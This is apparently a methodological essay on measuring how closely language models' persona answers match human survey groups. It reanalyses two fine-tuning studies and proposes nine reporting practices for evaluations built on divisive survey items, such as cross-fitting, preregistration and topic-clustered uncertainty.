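| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
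| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The American yardsticks come from the answer counts in the World Values Survey's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2024), and the Slovak ones come from the World Values Survey's counts for Slovakia. The Chinese ones are estimates based on the average of 2.8 and the 52% of Chinese respondents who answered 1.

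Czolgowski and Iyasele suspected that Chinese answers are easier to match because so many are at one end of the scale. Bielik's distance is about 87% of the yardstick for a single answer in all three countries, which supports their suspicion. They also saw weak evidence of regional closeness because Bielik matched Slovaks better than it matched Americans, but that evidence disappears after allowing for how widely each country's answers are spread.

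Random answers would be much closer to the Slovak and American publics than any of the three models was to its Slovak or American personas. This comparison is rough, because a persona's answers differ from the whole country's, but the gap is large. On this question, a model can get much closer to people's answers just by varying its own more.

The paper's description of Gemma conflicts with its reported distance. According to the paper, Gemma answers about 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. If it answered 7 for Chinese personas, its distance from them would be about (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47, but the reported distance is 0.199. Czolgowski and Iyasele didn't train Gemma, so this discrepancy doesn't affect their other results.

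Qwen answered 7 or 8 for most personas, including Chinese ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to its training on human feedback, because raters may have preferred warmer answers about God, but they didn't test a version of Qwen without that training. The choice of question can explain why China came out worst. Any model that answers 7 or 8 for most personas will be furthest from the country where most people answer 1, whoever built it. On a question where Chinese opinion was near 7, the same answers could have made China Qwen's best match.

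### Training on the worst-matched personas

Czolgowski and Iyasele next trained each model on the five personas it matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The training examples were each persona's most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, none about religion, so any gain on the question about God would have to come from something more general than memorising the answer.

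They ranked personas by the lower end of a bootstrap interval for the distance, to avoid picking ones that looked bad by chance. This is sensible, but it favours personas with many respondents. The interval was about 0.30 wide for a persona with 10 respondents and under 0.05 for one with more than 300, so a small persona needed a distance about 0.12 larger to make the list. That may be why people with medium or higher education dominated the worst-matched personas, a result the paper describes as unexpected.

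These are the average distances before and after training, some of them worked out from the paper's other figures:

| Model and personas | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, 5 American targets | 0.342 | 0.284 | −0.058 |
| Bielik, 12 other Americans | 0.266 | 0.274 | +0.008 |
| Bielik, 23 Slovaks | 0.249 | 0.217 | −0.032 |
| Bielik, 23 Chinese | 0.173 | 0.250 | +0.077 |
| Bielik, all 63 | 0.232 | 0.245 | +0.013 |
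| Qwen, 5 Chinese targets | 0.578 | 0.659 | +0.082 |
| Qwen, 18 other Chinese | 0.397 | 0.482 | +0.085 |
| Qwen, 23 Slovaks | 0.286 | 0.285 | −0.001 |
| Qwen, 17 Americans | 0.348 | 0.301 | −0.047 |
| Qwen, all 63 | 0.357 | 0.375 | +0.018 |

Training reduced Bielik's distance from its five targets by 16.8%, which is the paper's main positive result. Across all 17 American personas, the distance fell by only about 4%, from 0.288 to 0.277, and across all 63 personas it rose. Qwen moved further from four of its five targets, and its distance from the fifth barely changed.

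Percentages make the harm to Chinese personas look larger relative to the gain for the targets. The paper reports that Bielik's distance from Chinese personas rose by 50.2%, three times the 16.8% gain for the targets, but in absolute distance the loss was 0.077 and the gain 0.058. The same loss is a larger percentage when the model starts closer to a persona. For example, Bielik's distance from Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251% from a starting distance of only about 0.125.

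Bielik's gain is also statistically significant (*p* = 0.0024), with a Cohen's *d* of −4.4. But *d* is so large mainly because the five targets changed by similar amounts. The targets are five similar kinds of American, and their scores come from one training run and one question, so the *p*-value can't show whether another run or question would give the same result.

### Three explanations for Bielik's gain

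Bielik may have learned something about its targets. Alternatively, training may have raised its answers for everybody, which would help most where they had been much too low. Or the targets may have improved through regression to the mean, since Czolgowski and Iyasele chose them for their poor scores. Here is what each explanation predicts for Bielik's distance from each set of personas:

| | Targets | Other Americans | Slovaks | Chinese |
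|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the targets | Falls | Falls if they are similar | Little change | Little change |
| General upward shift | Falls most | Falls, unless already high enough | Falls | Rises |
| Regression to the mean | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Observed | −0.058 | +0.008 | −0.032 | +0.077 |

Of the 12 other American personas, six improved and six got worse, while 20 of the 23 Slovak personas improved. If Bielik had learned about Americans, the other American personas should have gained more than the Slovak ones.

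A general upward shift in Bielik's answers fits the results better. Before training, when Bielik answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with medium education, it gave the answer 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of real men in that group answered 10. A model that always gives one answer gets closer to a group as that answer moves toward the group's median, which is 8 in the United States, 7 in Slovakia and 1 in China. Moving up from 5 therefore brings the model closer to Americans and Slovaks but further from Chinese respondents. The other American personas started closer to the real respondents, perhaps because Bielik already gave higher answers for them, so they had less room to improve and some may have moved too high.

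Qwen's results support the same conclusion. Its adapter learned from Chinese answers, so if it had picked up anything about Chinese secularism, its answers for Chinese personas should have fallen, but they rose. For Chinese men over 65 with medium education, the distance grew from 0.637 to 0.723, an increase of about three-quarters of a step on the ten-point scale. It grew about as much for the other Chinese personas as for the targets. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Qwen's earlier training resisted an attempted downward shift, but their results show an upward one.

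One model was trained on data from Americans and another on data from Chinese people, and after training both gave higher numbers when asked about God. Perhaps the training examples taught both models to pick higher numbers, for reasons unrelated to religion or culture. This is a guess, but it is easy to test.

A shift alone probably can't explain the whole gain. No single answer can get closer than 0.33 to the American public, and Bielik ended 0.284 from its targets. Bielik probably also varied its answers more, which helps on this question whether or not the model has any information about Americans.

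Ordinary regression to the mean should be small. The researchers reused the same human answers, so sampling error in the survey largely cancels. They drew new answers from the model, but with 100 answers per persona, the error is only about 0.01. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured distances have a reliability of about 0.95. The targets' distance was 0.11 above the average, so running the untrained model again would lower it by about 0.005, less than a tenth of the observed fall. Qwen's targets, which the researchers chose in the same way, didn't improve at all.

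However, a trained model differs from the original by more than sampling noise. If training erased Bielik's quirks about particular kinds of American and made its answers for all of them more alike, the match would improve for the Americans it had matched worst and decline for those it had matched best. Something like this seems to have happened, since the targets started 0.076 further from their human counterparts than the other Americans did and ended only 0.010 further. As with the questions that were hard for Llama 3 and easier for Llama 3.1, picking the worst cases and then changing the model can produce an improvement that has little to do with the purpose of the change.

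Most of Bielik's gain therefore looks like a general shift, with some evening out among the Americans. Bielik may also have learned something about its targets, but these results can be explained without that.

### Why the harm fell on Chinese personas

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that training "redistributes rather than removes bias". Bielik's five worst-matched personas were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, with four aged over 65 and one aged 50 to 64.

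The choice of question made a result like this likely. The American and Chinese averages differ by 3.9 points, so the group gap between the two countries is at least 0.43, compared with only about 0.06 between Slovakia and the United States. On an item this divisive, answers that move toward the American average will usually move away from the Chinese one. A model could avoid this trade-off by answering differently for each persona, but not through a shift that affects every persona. Bielik's answers for Chinese personas were also already close to the bottom of the scale, where almost any disturbance would make them worse (the floor effect).

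On a question where all three countries agreed, the same shift would have helped or harmed all of them together, so the paper would have reported an improvement or some damage, but no redistribution. The finding shows that training on one country can harm another without the harm appearing in an average over everyone, though not how often that happens across survey questions.

The paper also reports that side effects grow systematically with cultural distance from the training targets. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.57 across the 58 non-target personas. But it measures cultural distance by each country's average answer, so distance takes only three values, two of them nearly identical, and the correlation mostly compares China with the other two countries.

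Redistribution also depends on using one adapter for all 63 personas. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) instead trains a separate adapter for each culture and uses it only for that culture. An adapter trained on Americans would never answer for a Chinese persona, so it couldn't cause this kind of harm. But that design would also make a general shift harder to spot, since higher answers from the American adapter would look like knowledge of Americans.

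### A reanalysis of the study

Czolgowski and Iyasele have published their code and data, so someone could test these explanations. The place to start is the model's average answer for each persona. Distances can't do the job, because they don't record whether an answer moved up or down. For each country, one could fit

after = *a* + *b* × before + κ × human

where "before" and "after" are the model's average answers for a persona and "human" is the average among the real people. A general shift would make *a* positive and similar in all three countries, with *b* near 1 and κ near 0. If Bielik had learned that Americans in general are religious, *a* would be positive mainly in the United States. Learning which kinds of American are more religious would give a positive κ there. And if training made all the answers for a country more alike, *b* would be below 1. With only 17 to 23 personas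 per country, the estimates would be rough, but they could distinguish a shift in one country from a shift everywhere.

The same person could measure ordinary regression to the mean by choosing the five worst personas using 50 of the 100 original answers and recalculating their distances with the other 50. This requires no new training.

Other checks need new adapters, but the existing ones took under 15 minutes each to train. The researchers could train one on five American personas picked at random and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled. If the shuffled version also brought Bielik closer to its targets, the gain would not come from the personas' beliefs. The researchers could also test the existing adapters on other questions, including some on which the three countries agree and some where a higher number means a less religious or less traditional answer. A model that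 had only learned to pick higher numbers would move in the wrong direction on some of these questions.

### Training on one side of a dispute

The second study uses far more questions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and tested whether they could still take the other side when asked.

They measured three things. *Default collapse* is how often the model takes the trained side when nobody tells it which side to take. For *recognition*, they described each side in turn and asked the model which of two answers fit it. For *steerability*, they instructed the model to answer from each side in turn. A question counted as recognized or steerable only if the model got both sides right.

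Their main experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail. GPT-4 wrote the questions to be divisive, with each of the two answers expressing one end of a cultural dimension. The set isn't based on any human survey. After training, Llama 3.1 took the trained side on every question. Its recognition fell from 76% to 11%, and its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%.

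The drop was smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a scale where 7 means following the instruction completely and 4 means a neutral answer, its score for arguing the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could still argue for that side, even though it almost never picked that side's answer from a list.

Dierking and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real survey questions from 124 Pew polls conducted since 2019. They compared very liberal Democrats with very conservative Republicans, and atheists with Protestants. They merged each question's options into two opposing answers and kept the question only if more than 65% of one group chose one answer and more than 65% of the other group chose the opposite, so the groups differed by at least 30 percentage points on every question kept. After they removed near-duplicates, 719 political and 97 religious questions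 remained. They held back 374 of the political questions and 50 of the religious ones for testing.

They trained one model toward each group. The results below are averages over the two models for each topic, and the last column shows what happened when they then trained the models on recognition questions:

| Topic and measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
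|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: takes the trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Politics: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Politics: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Religion: takes the trained side by default | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| Religion: recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| Religion: steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

The 50% in the first column averages the figures for two models that started far apart. On politics, the untrained model took the liberal side 82% of the time, so one model started at 82% and the other at 18%.

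In the main experiments, recognition and steerability fell together, and Dierking and colleagues suggest that the two are closely linked. The survey results fit this suggestion less well. On politics, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell, so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop. Even before training, at least 33% of the political questions were steerable but not recognized, since 46% passed the steerability test and only 13% passed the recognition test. Guessing separately for each group would pass a quarter of the questions. The 13% score therefore suggests that the model often picked the same answer for both groups, and may not have understood the recognition task.

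### Why this test needs opposed majorities

Selecting items by disagreement is better justified here than in most of the studies described so far. The test measures only whether a model follows both instructions, and a question on which the two majorities agree can't show that.

That argument requires the two groups to have opposite majorities, but the majorities don't have to reach 65%. The threshold mainly helps ensure that the survey has identified each group's side correctly. If 52% of a group support something, a sample of 200 members will show a majority against it more than a quarter of the time, but will almost never show 65% against it. Once the items are chosen, the scoring doesn't use the exact size of the gap, which the winner's curse would inflate.

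Suitable questions seem scarce. Dierking and colleagues tried the same rule on other survey collections and found too few questions with opposed majorities. They don't report how many questions the 124 Pew polls contained. If each had about 100, like the 15 polls behind OpinionQA, the 719 political questions were about 6% of all the questions in those polls.

### What the before-and-after comparison establishes

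The researchers chose the questions from human answers alone and tested the models on the same questions before and after training, so selection can't have created the fall in steerability on politics from 46% to 31%. With 374 questions, that fall is about four times its standard error. It is reasonable to conclude that one-sided training made these models worse at taking both sides of questions that strongly divide the two groups. The fall on religion, from 42% to 32%, could be chance, since its standard error is about 10 points with only 50 questions. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each model only once.

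These effect sizes apply only to the selected questions, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that the untrained model gives liberal answers to 82% of all political questions. On most poll questions, the two groups' majorities probably agree or are too small to meet the selection rule, so a typical answer wouldn't count as taking either side.

Dierking and colleagues also trained the models only on questions from the selected lists, so every example rewarded an answer that the other group's majority rejects. Ordinary survey data from very liberal Democrats would include many answers that conservatives share, so training on it might harm steerability less, though this experiment can't show how much less.

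The scoring ignores the size of the majority within a group. If 70% of conservatives support a policy, a model that answers as a conservative passes whether it gives "support" a probability of 55% or 99%. It could therefore exaggerate the difference between the parties on every question and still get a perfect score.

The recovery after recognition training is the hardest result to extend to ordinary questions. In the training examples, the right answer for one group was always the wrong answer for the other. A model could therefore do well by treating every question as a party dispute, and this would work equally well on the test questions because they passed the same filter. To check for this, researchers could give the trained models Pew questions on which majorities of both groups took the same side, and count how often the answer changes with the group named in the instruction.

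## How should an evaluation that uses divisive items be reported?

Readers could spot most of the distortions described so far if researchers published a few more numbers, most of them easy to produce. The nine practices in this section are proposals. Some are old ideas in statistics or psychology, but recent guidance on AI evaluation barely covers items chosen by group disagreement.

### What existing guidance covers

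The best-developed advice is about error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score, comparing two models question by question, and accounting for questions that come in related groups. He treats a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. That assumption fails when a researcher keeps only the questions with the largest group gaps. The standard error then describes how much the score might vary across other divisive questions, which may be very different from the rest of the pool.

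*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. An estimate of the wider accuracy needs a wider interval, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in general. But a wider interval doesn't correct for selecting items by group gap, because that selection pushes the average shift in one direction.

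*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the validity of 445 language model benchmarks. Developers had selected at least some items by rule in 46.2% of them and by random sampling in 17.1%, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The paper's checklist recommends choosing items that represent the whole task and, when adapting an existing dataset, comparing results on the new and original versions. If Santurkar and colleagues had followed the second recommendation, they would have steered their models on all 1,498 questions as well as the contentious 500. The checklist doesn't cover gaps between human groups or the sampling error in those gaps.

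*Preregistration* means publicly committing to hypotheses and methods before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices that researchers can adjust after seeing how a model behaves, including which scenarios or items to keep. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls models' estimates toward it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one well above the human range. Preregistration would stop a researcher from searching through those combinations for a preferred result, but a preregistered rule could still pick items with inflated gaps.

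*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to document changes to their procedures and to look for diverse test items. Its scope excludes building new evaluations, interpreting results, and measuring how likely models are to respond in certain ways. Testing a model's opinions on newly selected divisive items involves all three.

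Researchers also follow little of the guidance that exists. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public reporting on 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. None had a link to a preregistration. Any new proposal should therefore take little work to follow.

### Nine proposals

Suppose a survey asks 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats 600 yes/no questions, and the true gap between the parties averages 8 percentage points. A model answers as Democrats do. When a researcher tells it to answer as a Republican, it moves on average 20% of the way to the Republican answers. The researcher wants to report the results for the 40 most divisive questions. The rest of this section uses this example.

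| Proposed practice | Distortion it exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the pool, the rule and the dropped items | A selection that nobody can check | Preparing a file |
| Report the whole-pool result beside the selected one | Shifts that are large only because the gaps are | Running more questions |
| Cross-fit the gaps | The winner's curse | Getting individual survey answers |
| Rerun the unchanged model | Regression in the model's own errors, and effects of wording | Two or three times as many queries |
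| Include random and low-gap items | Differences that the model invents | A few dozen more items |
| Report the distance to both groups | A loss for one group behind a gain for the other | Almost none |
| Plot the shift against the gap threshold | A result that depends on the cut-off | Almost none after a whole-pool run |
| Fix the rule before seeing model results | A cut-off chosen to suit the result | Planning time |
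| Compute uncertainty by topic | Many items about one dispute counted as separate evidence | Labelling topics |

### The pool and the dropped items

The published file should have a row for each of the 600 questions, with its wording, its topic, each party's answers, the number of people who answered, the model's answers before and after steering, and whether the question met the selection rule. Anyone could then apply a different rule and see what changed.

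Running the whole pool is cheap when the test only involves prompting a model. With 20 repetitions before and after steering, 600 questions come to 24,000 short queries. When each question is expensive, a random sample of the dropped items will do. Suppose the shift is 4 points on the 40 selected questions and averages 1.43 points on 60 questions drawn at random from the other 560. The estimate for the pool is

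(40 × 4 + 560 × 1.43) / 600 ≈ 1.6 points

The pool isn't neutral either, because pollsters tend to ask about things people argue over. Wightman and colleagues also reached different conclusions from two reasonable sets of questions. So researchers shouldn't present the whole-pool figure as a measure of opinion in general. But it does show how much the final selection changed the result, and other researchers can reproduce the figure.

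### Cross-fitting the gaps

Cross-fitting applies Mosier's remedy for psychological tests to opinion items. Here the researcher would split each party's respondents at random into halves of 200, choose the 40 questions using one half, and measure the gaps between parties on those questions using the other. The researcher would then swap the halves, repeat the procedure, and average the two results.

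If Republicans said yes more often than Democrats in the first half, the researcher must subtract the Democrats' figure from the Republicans' in the second half too, even when the result is negative. Taking absolute values would count chance differences as real gaps again.

In the example, the 40 questions have an average gap of 25 points in the half of the data used to select them and 20 points in the other half. The model shifts by 4 points on these questions. The correct estimate is that it crossed 20% of the gap, which comes from dividing by 20. Dividing by 25 gives only 16%.

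Using only half the respondents makes the selection a little worse. The selected questions have a true gap of about 20 points, compared with about 21 when all 800 respondents are used. Each random split also gives a slightly different list, which is awkward for a benchmark that needs fixed items. The researcher could instead select the questions using all the respondents and shrink the observed gaps by their reliability, calculated from the group sizes. This also works when a pollster publishes only percentages.

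Cross-fitting removes only sampling error. Respondents in both halves read the same wording in the same month, so a gap caused by a loaded phrase or a passing news story will appear in both halves.

### A slope for the whole pool

Some researchers drop low-gap items because they dilute the average. There is a way to keep every item without that problem, which is to regress the model's movement on the human gap:

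movement = *a* + κ × gap + error

For each question, the gap is the Republicans' percentage of yes answers minus the Democrats', and the movement is the change in the model's percentage. Both can be negative. As before, the slope κ estimates the fraction of the gap that the model crossed. The intercept *a* captures a general tendency, unrelated to party, to say yes more often. The slope depends most on items with large gaps, so it uses them efficiently without discarding the others.

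Sampling error in the gaps pulls the slope toward zero. If the true gaps in the example have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. Sampling error in half the survey adds about 25 to that variance. The covariance between movement and gap, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, is 20. The ordinary slope is therefore 20/125, or 0.16, which matches the naive 16%.

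The two halves of the survey offer a correction:

κ = cov(movement, gap in one half) / cov(gap in one half, gap in the other)

The sampling errors in the halves are independent, so on average they add nothing to this fraction's denominator, which is 100. The slope is then 0.20. The correction assumes that the model's movement is unrelated to the survey's errors, which could be false if the model had memorised the published results.

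Keeping the whole pool also makes the estimate of the fraction more precise. If quirks of wording and other influences typically move an answer by 6 points, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points with all 600 questions and 4.6 with only the 40 most divisive.

The main weakness of a single slope is that it can hide a nonlinear relationship between the gap and the movement in the model's answers. A model whose answers move a long way whenever it detects a party issue, however small the gap, may still have a slope that looks reasonable. Plotting the average movement for several ranges of gap would show the jump near zero. The slope also uses average answers, so it misses changes in the spread of answers on questions with more than two options. It should therefore supplement the alignment score, not replace it.

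### Controls and low-gap items

Changing the format of a question can shift a model's answers even when the model itself is unchanged. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions to five models, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A steering effect of the same size would be unconvincing without a control.

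The researcher can repeat the original prompt to measure chance variation and add a run with a neutral instruction to measure the effect of any added wording. For a trained model, a copy trained on shuffled answers serves the same purpose but requires another training run. No instruction is perfectly neutral, however. For example, "Answer as a survey respondent" may push a model toward the average American's answers. Trying three or four neutral wordings and reporting all the results would show whether the wording matters.

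Only low-gap items can show that a model portrays the parties as disagreeing on a question where they mostly agree. They add little to a measure of which party the model is closer to. The researcher could take the 40 questions with the smallest gaps and 40 chosen at random, have the model answer them as each party, and report how much its answers differ between the parties. The report should keep these results separate from the headline average.

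A small observed gap does not prove that the groups agree, however, because choosing the smallest gaps also favors questions whose gaps came out too small by chance. In the example survey, questions with an observed gap of zero would have true gaps averaging nearly 3 points, so even a perfect model would show small differences on them.

Evaluators can report the distance to both groups without running new queries. On the 40 selected questions, the example model goes from 20 points away from Republicans to 16, and from 0 points away from Democrats to 4. The second pair of numbers mirrors the first here because the model stays between the parties, but readers can't know that unless they see both pairs. If the model had moved closer to both parties, it would have become more accurate about people in general, which is a different finding.

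### The threshold and when to choose it

A 20-point threshold may be reasonable, but so are 10 and 15. Here is how the choice affects the example, if gaps and sampling errors follow normal distributions:

| Smallest observed gap kept | Questions kept | Average observed gap | Average true gap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 393 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 223 | 16.1 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
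| 15 | 108 | 20.2 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 44 | 24.5 | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 15 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

The shift almost triples from the top row to the bottom, but it is 20% of the true gap in every row. A plot of these numbers would show that the threshold changes the size of the shift but not the model's responsiveness. If the fraction rose with the threshold, the model would be following famous disputes better than minor ones. The rows share many questions, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Separate ranges, such as 5 to 10 points and 10 to 15, avoid that overlap.

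A researcher who sees such a plot before choosing a threshold could pick whichever one suits the argument. Researchers can prevent this by registering the selection rule, the list of items and the main analysis before running the model. The rule uses only human answers, so they can write it without knowing anything about the model.

Vaccaro seems right that preregistration is more necessary when experiments cost little, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. She was replying to the economist John Horton and his co-authors, who argue that preregistration suits traditional experiments, whose high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions, but doubt that it helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting, because rerunning the published version doesn't reveal the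 others. A more troublesome objection to preregistration is that researchers may already know how current models behave on popular survey questions, in which case registering a rule proves little.

Waiting for a new model would deal with that. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered its protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. Someone with a list of divisive items could do the same, and the delay would be almost the only drawback.

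Researchers can also change their plans for good reasons, as long as they report the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of clinical answers, includes a table of registered and actual analyses. The registered plan excluded empty answers, but the actual analysis gave GPT-5.2's a score of 4. The table also gives the result under the original plan, in which the predicted effect was significant for five of six models, all except GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.08).

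### Uncertainty by topic

Suppose the 40 selected questions include ten on each of four topics, and the model's average shift is 7 points on immigration, 5 on guns, 3 on abortion and 1 on climate policy. The overall average is 4 points. If shifts within a topic have a standard deviation of 3 points, treating all 40 questions as independent gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 5.2 points.

Treating the four topic averages as the observations gives a standard error of 1.29. With so few topics, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, so it runs from −0.1 to 8.1. The researcher has good evidence about these four disputes but can't be confident that the model would move toward Republicans on others.

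When topics have different numbers of questions, the researcher can use Miller's clustered standard error. It adds up the deviations from the overall average within each topic before squaring them, so that errors shared by a topic don't cancel. On three real benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that clustered errors were 1.1 to 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones. The formula tends to give too small an error when there are only a few topics (1.12 in this example). *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired and clustered intervals, so the researcher mostly just has to label the questions.

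People can disagree about those labels, because a question about immigrants' access to abortion could be filed under immigration or abortion. A researcher who uses the pollster's own categories, or sets the labels at the same time as the selection rule, at least can't choose the grouping that gives the narrowest interval.

### The example as a finished report

Here is the sentence that many papers would print:

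> Told to answer as a Republican, the model moved 4 points toward Republican opinion, closing 16% of the partisan gap.

The arithmetic is correct, but both numbers mislead. The 4 points are two and a half times the average shift over the pool, so the model looks more changeable than it is on a typical question. The 16% is too low because sampling error inflated the gap, so the model looks less responsive than it is. Correcting only the percentage would make the sentence more impressive and still leave out the selection. An honest version is longer:

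> On the 40 of 600 questions that divide the parties most, the instruction moved the model 4 points toward Republicans, a fifth of the 20-point gap between the parties. Over all 600 questions, it moved the model 1.6 points, a fifth of the average 8-point gap.

The full results would fit in one table. The distances do not account for sampling error, and the last interval assumes the pool covers 30 topics of equal size whose average shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

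| | 40 selected questions | All 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, as observed in half the survey | 25 | 8.9 |
| Average gap, corrected for sampling error | 20 | 8 |
| Distance from Republicans, before and after | 20, 16 | 8, 6.4 |
| Distance from Democrats, before and after | 0, 4 | 0, 1.6 |
| Shift toward Republicans | 4 | 1.6 |
| Shift after a neutral instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the gap crossed, uncorrected | 16% | 18% |
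| Share of the gap crossed, corrected | 20% | 20% |
| 95% interval for the shift, by topic | −0.1 to 8.1 | 1.0 to 2.2 |

The smaller shift is better established than the larger one because it comes from 30 topics instead of four. Along with the table, the researcher would link to the registered rule and the file of all 600 questions, plot the shift against the threshold, and give the results for low-gap items.

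### Small pools

These methods work less well with ten questions than with 600. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether rewording questions would stop models from giving socially approved answers instead of representative ones. They used ten questions from an American election survey and 5,441 simulated people. Drawing a new set of simulated people barely changed the average distance from human answers (a standard deviation of 0.0008), so the results looked extremely precise. But when they treated the questions as the unit of analysis, most of the average effects did not generalise beyond those ten questions.

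Keeping only the three or four most divisive questions from such a pool would make this worse. It is better to use all ten, report the shift for each, and limit the claim to those questions. Cross-fitting still works because it splits the respondents, not the questions. The slope is less useful because, with ten questions like those in the example, its standard error would be about 19 percentage points, almost as large as the 20% it estimates.

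### Secret test items

Publishing every item lets developers train on the test. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who wants broadly capable AI systems and a developer who wants a high score. If the evaluator always uses the same known tasks, the developer does best by specialising in them. Drawing tasks at random from a hidden pool makes broader improvement worthwhile for the developer, but only if the developer has a reasonable idea of what might come up.

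The secret leaks with use. In a simplified version of their model, the upper limit on the harm from leakage grows in proportion to

*kt* / (*kt* + *F*)

where *k* is the number of tasks revealed in each round, *t* is the number of rounds and *F* is the number of possible tasks. If an evaluator revealed 40 tasks per round from a universe of 600, this fraction would be a quarter after five rounds and a half after 15. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier.

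An evaluator with secret opinion items can still publish the selection rule, the size of the pool, the number of items on each topic, the distribution of group gaps and the whole-pool result. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, to prove later that the items had been fixed in advance. Retired items could then go into the public file, but outsiders would have to trust the evaluator until then. The questions must also be new, because a question from a published poll isn't secret. Even then, a developer can easily guess that a list of divisive items will include abortion and guns.

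### Stress tests

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether a model can fail under pressure, for example by refusing to present one side of a bitter dispute. Choosing the most divisive questions is then sensible, and the whole-pool average and slope are unnecessary. The researcher can report that "the model failed on 12 of 40 questions chosen for extreme disagreement", but not that "the model fails 30% of the time", because the test can't show how often the model fails in general.

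The report still needs to include the selection rule, the date the researcher fixed it, and the unchanged-model control. If the researcher picked the questions because the model had already failed on them, they should do a new run before claiming that a later version has improved. A model that passes also needs testing on low-gap items before anyone concludes that it represents both sides fairly.
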